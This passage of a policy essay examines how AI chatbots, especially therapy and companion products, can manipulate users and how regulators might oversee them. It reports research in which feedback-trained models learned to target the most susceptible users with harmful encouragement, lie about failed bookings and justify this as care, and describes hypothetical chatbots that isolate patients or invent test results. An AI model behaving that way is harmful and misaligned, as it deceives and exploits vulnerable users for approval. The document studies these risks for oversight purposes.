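A chatbot can also learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with users, the users rated its replies, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings. In the therapy scenarios, users described temptations such as drug use, violence or theft. Some users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and within a few rounds it learned to encourage them.

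In the most worrying version, only 2% of users responded in this way. The model learned to recognise them from information about their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To a company reading a few dozen ordinary conversations, the model would have looked like a good therapist.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect in the therapy scenarios. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in a ticket-booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original model.

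When Williams and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. They acknowledge that this reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its words, but it still shows why a chatbot's stated good intentions are a poor defence in the fourth hard case.

The study used simulated users and small models from 2024, so it doesn't show how often commercial products behave like this. But the GPT-4o update, which also used thumbs-up ratings, suggests that a milder version of the problem can arise in a real product.

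### AI against expert persuaders

Chatbots can now persuade people more effectively than professionals can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about another topic, AI raised agreement by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition by 8.3. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters raised agreement by 9.7 points.

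In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

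Under Simon's definition, a stream of factual claims is persuasion only if people can inspect the claims. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants could barely tell which were wrong. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. A system that makes many claims because they persuade people, without regard to whether they are true, is manipulative on Klenk's account, even though it appears well informed.

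Users' opinions of a chatbot also can't establish whether it is manipulating them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models were allowed to lie, and could shift belief substantially in both directions. People rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it. Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information made the promotion much less effective, which suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce the problem.

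### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies to anyone who puts such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only if a set of conditions are all met.

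| Condition | What the Act requires | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Instructions, training rewards and conversations |
| Distortion | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | What users understood when they decided |
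| Changed decision | A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | A comparison with users who did not meet the technique |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person or others, actual or reasonably likely | Outcomes over time |

Subliminal techniques are the easiest to recognise. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* cites the guidelines' example of text or images that flash past in a video too quickly for the viewer to notice. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply, because a model may learn things from its users that nobody at the company chose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The phrase "objective or effect" supports that reading, though a company could still argue that manipulation its engineers never chose was not purposeful.

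Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, under similar conditions about distortion and harm (Paul, Weiss, *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*). Severe depression may well count as a disability. Gullibility and over-reliance on a chatbot are not on the list, although the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to target users with these traits. A regulator would probably have to use Article 5(1)(a) to protect such users.

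The ban also leaves out a lot of manipulation. Most people would call the technique in the goodbye messages manipulative, but staying 80 seconds longer is not significant harm. A regulator would have to show that the delays add up to something serious, such as lost sleep or abandoned friendships. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also places "lawful persuasion" outside the ban, so the ban's scope depends heavily on a distinction between persuasion and manipulation that philosophers can't agree on.

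### The medical exception

Therapy often changes how patients think by means they don't fully understand, so the Act has to avoid banning it. *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, states that the prohibitions should not affect lawful medical practices, "such as psychological treatment of a mental disease", if these comply with the applicable law and medical standards. It gives the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative as an example of such a standard. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create an exemption by itself.

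The depression chatbot could rely on this passage if it were a certified device and its patients had consented. A wellness app such as Ash would have much more difficulty, because a company that avoids device law by insisting that its product doesn't treat disorders can hardly claim that its techniques are medical treatment. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that companies might stretch an exception for therapy by putting therapeutic claims in their terms of service. The requirement to follow the applicable law should stop the crudest attempts, since an uncertified product that claims to treat depression would be breaking device law.

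The recital does not specify what patients have to consent to. Agreeing to talk to an AI is not enough. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to one, and knowing didn't protect them. Meaningful consent would cover the kinds of technique the chatbot uses, whether it may withhold explanations, and what its maker trained it to maximise. Patients would also need to be able to stop without the chatbot pleading with them to stay.

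Consent can also go out of date. A patient who agreed to use one version of a chatbot in January may be talking to another version in June, with techniques nobody described to them. The maker could ask for consent again whenever an update changes how the chatbot influences people, though patients who had to agree every month would soon stop reading the requests.

Treatment may have effects that the patient did not agree to. A patient who consents to treatment for depression, for example, has not obviously consented to preferring software over a friend. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day randomised trial in which participants talked with ChatGPT every day about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The support was better only for people who chose it. The researchers also asked participants before and after whom they would choose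 to talk to about personal issues, and the conversations shifted these preferences whether or not they had chosen the support.

### What a regulator would have to measure

An inspector looking for a manipulative technique could start with the chatbot's instructions and the reward used in training, but would also need to read conversations if the model had learned to treat a few users differently. If 2% of users are susceptible, the inspector has to read the conversations of 149 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible user, and about 500 to expect ten.

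A more efficient test would use pairs of simulated patients who differ in a single trait. Two patients might have the same history and problem, but one is independent and the other is inclined to do whatever the chatbot suggests. If the chatbot encouraged only the compliant patient to stop taking medication, the inspector would have strong evidence of targeting. Williams and colleagues compared a model's reasoning for such pairs. Paired tests can detect targeting only for traits that the inspector thinks to vary.

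Applying the Act's third condition requires knowing what a person would otherwise have decided. Nobody can observe that for an individual, but a randomised comparison can show it for a group, as the goodbye experiment did. Usually only the company can run such a comparison on real users. Many companies routinely compare versions of a product to see which one people use more, so a regulator would need the power to see those existing tests or demand a new one.

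Whether users could still make an informed decision is harder to establish. One approach is to tell some of them exactly what the chatbot is doing and see whether it still influences their decisions as much. A large drop would suggest that the influence depended on concealment, though people may also resist sound advice because they resent the attempt to persuade them. If the influence survives, the technique may still be manipulative. Guilt, for example, works on people who know it is being used, so the test gives useful evidence about secrecy but much weaker evidence about pressure.

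### Two chatbots with the same trial result

Two hypothetical chatbots for depression each reduce symptoms by 3.5 points more than a convincing sham. The first helps patients test their gloomy thoughts against the facts. The second tells patients that their friends are to blame for their sadness and that it alone understands them. The second chatbot's patients see less of the people they argue with, feel relieved, and report less depression. Even a perfectly conducted trial would show no difference between the two chatbots on the main outcome.

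Better outcome measures, such as a questionnaire about friendships, might reveal what the second chatbot was doing, but they can't detect all manipulation. A third chatbot might get patients to exercise by inventing a frightening test result, and leave them healthier with their friendships intact. A trial would record the benefit, but the deception would appear only in the conversations, and patients who never discovered it might rate the chatbot highly.

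A technique can be manipulative whether or not it works. The covert political chatbot barely influenced its users, but they had as much reason to object as if it had succeeded.

Treatments still need trials, because patients have no reason to accept the risks of an intervention that does nothing. But a regulator also has to examine the method. The FDA's special controls for computerised therapy already require makers to validate the model of therapy they use. Under a similar rule for chatbots, the agency could refuse the second product despite its trial result, because no validated therapy for depression works by turning patients against their friends.

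## Oversight of AI that is not sold as treatment

The FDA could reject a chatbot that sets patients against their friends only if the chatbot is a medical device. If the same company sold the same conversations as friendship, it would not need a trial or a plan for updates, and device law would not require it to report injuries. Many products are designed to influence people but are not sold as treatment, including companions, tutors, coaching agents that set goals with users and follow up on them, and general chatbots trained to be warm and encouraging.

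### Which parts of device oversight would transfer

A device maker has to declare what its product is for, which assumes the product has a fixed purpose. An AI tutor or exercise coach has one, and the maker of an AI companion could declare that it is meant to make users less lonely. A general chatbot has no single purpose, since the same person may use it for a tax form, a recipe and a break-up in one evening. But its maker chooses what to reward in training and which behaviors to build in, such as suggesting a break or declining to confirm a delusion. The maker could declare the intended effects of these choices, even though it can't list every use.

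Evidence of benefit depends on having a single condition to treat, a known group of users, and something to compare the product with. An AI maths tutor comes close to meeting these requirements, because a school can compare marks in classes with and without it. A trial of a general chatbot across all its users would show much less. Suppose 5% of users talk to it about low mood and improve by 2 points on a depression scale compared with similar people who don't use it, while nobody else changes. The average gain across all users is then 0.1 points. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, a trial needs about 140 people in each group to detect a difference of 2 points, and about 56,000 in each group to detect a difference of 0.1.

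Few therapy companies will ever have that many patients, but the largest chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Their makers could detect even a small rise in serious harm, provided they measured how users were doing as well as how long they stayed. As with updates to a therapy chatbot, the most useful comparison would be between two versions of the same product, such as one with a new memory feature and one without.

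Limits on change require a short list of planned changes and a specification for everything else. They don't transfer to general models, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways that nobody listed. Pass marks could still be used. A maker could publicly commit, before seeing any results, to hold back a model that flatters users more or misses more crises than the one it replaces. OpenAI's promise to let sycophancy block a launch is a step in this direction, but the company sets the pass mark and can change it.

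Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing an injury and connecting it with the product. For a prescribed device, that may be the prescriber. A general chatbot has no prescriber, but its maker usually has the conversations. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show possible signs of suicidal planning, or about 170,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would require about 2,000 reviewers every day. Individual reports make sense for deaths and serious injuries that a maker learns about, such as through a family's complaint. For slower harms, a regulator would learn more from data on how often they occur.

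Inspection by outsiders transfers best to AI that is not sold as treatment because it doesn't require a diagnosis or a fixed purpose. Inspectors can send simulated users to a chatbot, read its standing instructions or check what its training rewarded. The test interface that the MIT team proposed at the FDA's November 2025 hearing would work as well for a companion product as for a therapy product. Miguel Amador of Complear Health said at the same hearing that the United States also lacks shared testing facilities and networks for pooling data from actual use, according to the FDA's minutes.

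### State laws on AI therapy

Since 2025, several US states have regulated chatbots based on what they do or appear to do, whether or not the maker claims they treat a disease.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for scheduling or notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. It also bars them from claiming that their AI can provide such care, or knowingly programming it to make that claim.

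Utah permits therapy chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) cover generative chatbots that converse as a therapist might, if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. The "reasonable person" test closes a gap in device law, because a company can't avoid the Utah law just by wording its claims carefully.

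The table sets out these laws beside the first two on companions.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Only licensed people may provide or advertise therapy | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, therapy | No AI programmed to deliver mental health care, and no claims that it can | $15,000 per violation |
| Utah, therapy | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, don't sell users' conversations, don't use them to target advertising | $2,500 per violation |
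| New York, companions | Remind users that they are not talking to a human, refer people in crisis to help | $15,000 per day |
| California, companions | Keep a crisis protocol, remind known minors to take breaks, report yearly from July 2027 | In private lawsuits, $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |

Neither the Illinois law nor the Nevada law exempts products that the FDA has reviewed. As worded, both would ban Unpacked, Limbic's telephone therapy, even though clinicians supervise it and the FDA has admitted it to a pilot. Both probably allow a general chatbot with no clinical evidence, as long as nobody presents it as therapy. Illinois also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". A therapist supervising a chatbot might break that rule by running software that looks for suicidal intent, the safeguard the FDA's advisers cared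 about most.

Enforcement will be easiest against advertisements because anyone can read them. Soon after the Illinois ban was signed, Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, doubted that other enforcement would be simple. To prove that a general chatbot provides therapy, the state would need access to private conversations. The word "knowingly" in Nevada's law creates a further problem. Some chatbots claim to be licensed therapists although nobody programmed them to, and a company that has never checked for such claims may be in a better legal position than one that has.

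Utah comes closest to device regulation by offering a defence to chatbot companies accused of breaking its professional licensing rules. To use the defence, a company must have filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must set out the chatbot's purposes and limits, involve licensed therapists, give users a way to report harm, provide for regular reviews of safety and efficacy, and put users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. The company must also test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its replies are no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional.

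No study could prove that last point in its literal sense, because no finite study can rule out a tiny increase in risk. Suppose the state accepted up to half a percentage point of extra risk, and 1% of people in either kind of therapy suffered a serious event. A trial would need about 6,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot stayed within that margin. The filed policy is still useful without such a trial, because it gives the state a written commitment it can check.

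### State laws on companions

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, defines a companion as any chatbot capable of human-like, adaptive conversation that can meet a user's social needs. This probably covers a general chatbot that remembers its users, since the exemption for productivity tools applies only to bots that people use solely for productivity. It may also cover an AI tutor that builds a relationship with a pupil. Washington's newer law exempts narrowly tailored educational tools, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) explains.

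Reminders are the most common duty and probably the weakest. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice to every user at the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and another at least every three hours as the conversation continues. California requires three-hourly reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see the three-hour notice. Tom Maddox, a member of the FDA's committee, argued that reminders can't overcome automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, and that regulators may have to limit what such systems are allowed to do. The British experiment supports this view, since a prominent AI label did not make the chatbot less persuasive.

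California's annual reports will include the number of times an operator referred someone to crisis services, and the state will publish them. But a rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the product has more users, or that its detector has become more sensitive. The law restricts the reports to listed items, which exclude the number of users, so readers won't be able to calculate a referral rate from the reports alone.

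The duty to protect known minors also gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages, because a company that never checks has fewer obligations to its teenage users than one that does.

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. A penalty of $15,000 a day is about $5.5 million a year, which would ruin a small company but have little effect on a large one. California instead lets injured users sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on an agency's budget. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because the damages could be large. A user still has to show that the violation caused an injury, and it would be difficult to prove that a missing reminder made a teenager ill.

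Two more laws, in Oregon and Washington, will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes them as a new generation because they extend to design and the ways products keep people engaged. According to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, Oregon's law requires operators to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, while Washington's requires hourly reminders for minors and protocols for detecting eating disorders. Oregon's rule addresses the "I need you" messages from the goodbye experiment much more directly than a reminder does, though only for minors. MultiState adds that both states struggled to define "companion" clearly.

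### The federal inquiry and incident rules for frontier developers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and how they design their characters. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry does not set rules for how chatbots behave. However, the FTC can use it to obtain internal test results of the kind that companion companies normally keep private and a device maker would have to show the FDA.

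State laws also require developers of frontier models, the most powerful general models, to report incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both set shorter reporting deadlines than those for medical devices.

| Rules | What a company has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federal device law | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions that may involve the device | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed |
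| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving a frontier model | 72 hours |

The reportable events differ more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon. One user's suicide after months of conversation would not normally qualify, although it could well be reportable if the chatbot were a medical device. A large developer may therefore have to report a dangerous loss of control within days but have no deadline for reporting that its chatbot encouraged a teenager to hide a noose.

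A legislature could close this gap by adding a user's death or serious injury to the list of reportable incidents, with a deadline closer to the 30 days in the device rule. A 72-hour deadline suits a stolen model or an escaping agent, but a company would need longer to read a dead user's conversations and speak to the family.

### What developers do themselves

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The same month, Anthropic released Petri, free software in which one AI model plays the user and another scores the replies for problems such as sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Outsiders can use Petri to repeat this kind of test on any model they have access to. None of these tests tracks how real users fare, and each company decides which score is good enough.

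Companies have also begun to treat minors differently. Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI estimates from an account's activity whether the user is a minor and applies stricter settings if so. Such estimates will misclassify some people. If 10% of users are minors, and the software identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults, a third of the flagged accounts will belong to adults. The company can ask those adults for proof of age, but minors the software misses will keep using the adult version.

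In the newest arrangement, outside assessors work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. Assessors like these could see training rewards and internal experiments, which is the evidence a regulator would need to establish that a company had trained a manipulative product. But METR is best known for measuring what AI agents can do by themselves, which requires different skills from psychiatry. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a company could decline to be examined.

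### The case for device-style duties

The argument for going further has four premises:

1. Some of these systems influence people strongly enough to do serious harm.
2. Their makers control much of that influence, or could measure it.
3. Users can't protect themselves simply by choosing better products.
4. Device-style duties would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

There is good evidence that these systems can strongly influence people, from controlled experiments on persuasion and on how AI companions reply when users say goodbye. The evidence of serious harm is thinner, because it comes from clinical notes and chat logs that have no comparison group. Together, the evidence is enough to justify requiring companies to investigate further, but it is a weaker basis for banning products.

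Makers have some control over whether their products manipulate users, since the companion app Flourish did not use emotional pressure. Models can also learn manipulation that nobody intended. This strengthens the case for testing, because only the makers are in a position to catch the problem before release.

Users' reactions in the companion and conspiracy experiments suggest that they are poor judges of subtle influence. Competition may discourage clumsy pressure, but it may also encourage pressure that people enjoy.

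Whether the cost is acceptable depends on the duty. A full clinical trial of a general chatbot would be expensive and, for the reasons already given, not very informative. Comparing two versions of the chatbot, reporting known deaths and giving outside testers access would cost a large company little per person affected. A tutoring company with five employees might find even these duties burdensome.

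### Protected speech

The strongest legal objection to this oversight is that a chatbot produces words, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts how the government can regulate them. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) strengthened this objection.

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy. The state barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support. Lower courts upheld the law as a rule about professional conduct. By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court held that talk therapy is speech and that Colorado had allowed one viewpoint while forbidding another. Such a law must survive strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, which requires the state to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

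The Court warned that professional consensus can be wrong. The American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, so a law from that era against "substandard care" could have silenced counsellors who affirmed their gay clients. A chatbot regulator that approves only validated therapy might likewise enforce a consensus that turns out to be wrong.

Companies are already using the conversion therapy ruling to challenge other laws. In *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026) describe xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, filed in April, and a suit against New York by RealPage, a rental software company. Colorado repealed the disputed provisions in May, leaving xAI's case uncertain, and RealPage's request to block New York's law was still pending in July. NetChoice, a technology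 industry group, argues in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that governments can't escape the First Amendment by relabelling speech as conduct. Bloomberg Law also expects the ruling to reach well beyond conversion therapy (*Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases*, 2026).

The decision leaves more room for regulation than those uses of it suggest. The Court distinguished Colorado's law from licensing rules, which traditionally concern a professional's qualifications, and from malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove injury. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a rule that favours no viewpoint would raise a harder question, and that such rules in health care may well deserve less scrutiny. The Illinois ban depends on who provides therapy, not on the views they express, so it looks safer than Colorado's law did, though it isn't certain to survive.

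Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies over her son's death proceed, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports a ruling that personalised social media feeds for minors are not free speech but a "mirror" of users' own interests. A sycophantic chatbot also mirrors its user to some degree, but it composes its own sentences, whereas a feed mostly selects what other people have written, so a court could easily treat the two differently.

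A legislature can reduce the risk by regulating how companies test their products instead of what the products may express. A rule that no chatbot may support a user's decision to leave their family would be very hard to defend after *Chiles*. A duty to measure flattery, report deaths and admit inspectors favours no view, although a company could still dispute whether "flattery" is a factual category. Oregon's ban on simulated romance with minors falls between the two, because it targets what a chatbot expresses but protects children from a particular kind of pressure.

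### Access, measurement and capacity

Regulation could also take away the only help some people have. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective new treatment too early. Research on older digital tools offers some support for this. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told the FDA's committee that self-guided tools work for untreated people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety, and that digital tools help most when someone has no other care.

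That is a good argument against a ban, particularly one that makes no exception for products with trial results. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report deaths or test new versions, because those duties would take a product off the market only if the results were bad or the cost drove the company out. The committee also worried that poorer patients might someday get chatbots while others get human therapists. If that happens, poorer patients will most need someone to check the chatbots, because they will have the fewest alternatives.

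The lack of an agreed measure of benefit is a harder problem. An AI companion might make a widower happier but less inclined to meet anyone new, and people will disagree about whether he is better off. Rebecca Haigler of Healthsperien told the committee that even psychiatry has few clear biological markers. Regulators would do better to start with outcomes that almost everyone agrees are bad, such as lost sleep, missed crises and users who want to stop but can't. They can also reasonably expect a maker that advertises a benefit, such as higher marks or less loneliness, to measure it.

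Diana Zuckerman's doubts about an understaffed FDA apply even more to an agency that would have to monitor every chatbot. But many products run on a few foundation models, so inspectors could test those models thoroughly and sample the products built on them. Nicholas Jacobson's idea of auditing developers' own testing would also reduce the number of staff needed. Auditing methods works only if auditors sometimes repeat the tests, because a company can follow an impressive procedure and still use easy test questions.

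### Authorisation as a shield

American law partly supports Michael Abrams's fear that companies would hide behind an FDA decision. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval of a device blocks most state-law claims that the device should have been safer. In 1996, the Court had allowed such claims against a device cleared through the easier 510(k) route. If general chatbots needed premarket approval, their users could lose a right to sue that they have now.

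The remedy is to write the law so that compliance doesn't protect a company. SB 243 does this by stating that its duties add to those under other laws. Utah instead rewards good practice with a defence, though only against charges under the licensing rules. The defence gives companies a reason to file a policy, but the state then has to check whether they follow it.

This leaves open who should pay when a product built on someone else's model injures a user. Jacobson told the committee that developers should bear the main responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of Verily said that the companies that deploy a system now usually carry the liability instead. He suggested that the industry estimate such risks as insurers do and agree in advance who covers the losses.

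### Proposals for a new regime

Some proposals rely mainly on informing users. Andy Molnar, who works on digital health policy, asked the FDA for labels stating each product's intended use, evidence and limits, with more detail for riskier products. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association wanted a public list of the mental health tools that the FDA has cleared. Both would help someone choosing an app but would do little for a person who opens a general chatbot to write a letter and ends up talking about despair.

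Clinician-style licensing goes further. In Patricia Arean's version, professional organisations might grant the licence, and patients' progress would still be measured after release. Licensing suits a product that does one recognisable job, such as therapy or perhaps tutoring, but no profession corresponds to a general chatbot. A regulator could limit the licence to the chatbot's behaviour in conversations about mental health, but the chatbot would first have to detect such conversations.

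Trister proposed a scale for health care AI modeled on the six levels of automation that engineers have agreed on for self-driving cars. Those levels depend on how much of the driving the car does and whether a person has to be ready to take over. The health care scale would run from wellness coaching to fully autonomous triage and diagnosis, and Trister argued that regulators need this common language before they can write consistent tests. The scale would distinguish Unpacked, which clinicians supervise, from a therapist chatbot that works alone. It is less informative about an AI companion, which is highly autonomous because nobody supervises it but performs no medical task that would give it a place on the scale. Autonomy also doesn't measure influence, since a closely supervised chatbot can be very persuasive.

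A measured effect on users could also trigger oversight, which would extend John Whyte's idea of classifying wellness products by what they do in practice. A law could require makers of chatbots with more than a million users to introduce major features to a random half of a sample first, and to ask both halves about their sleep, mood and time with friends. About 1,600 people in each half would be enough to detect an average difference between the halves of a tenth of a standard deviation. If users with the feature did worse by more than a set amount, the maker would have to hold it back, investigate and admit inspectors.

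This approach doesn't depend on what a company claims, and it fits the Court's reasoning in *Chiles* fairly well because the duties follow from evidence of harm. But companies would run the measurements that decide their own obligations, so the law would have to set the questions and the sample size, and someone independent would have to hold the answers. The approach would also miss small companies that make companion chatbots, whose users may be the most attached, so inspectors would still need the power to test any chatbot after a serious complaint.
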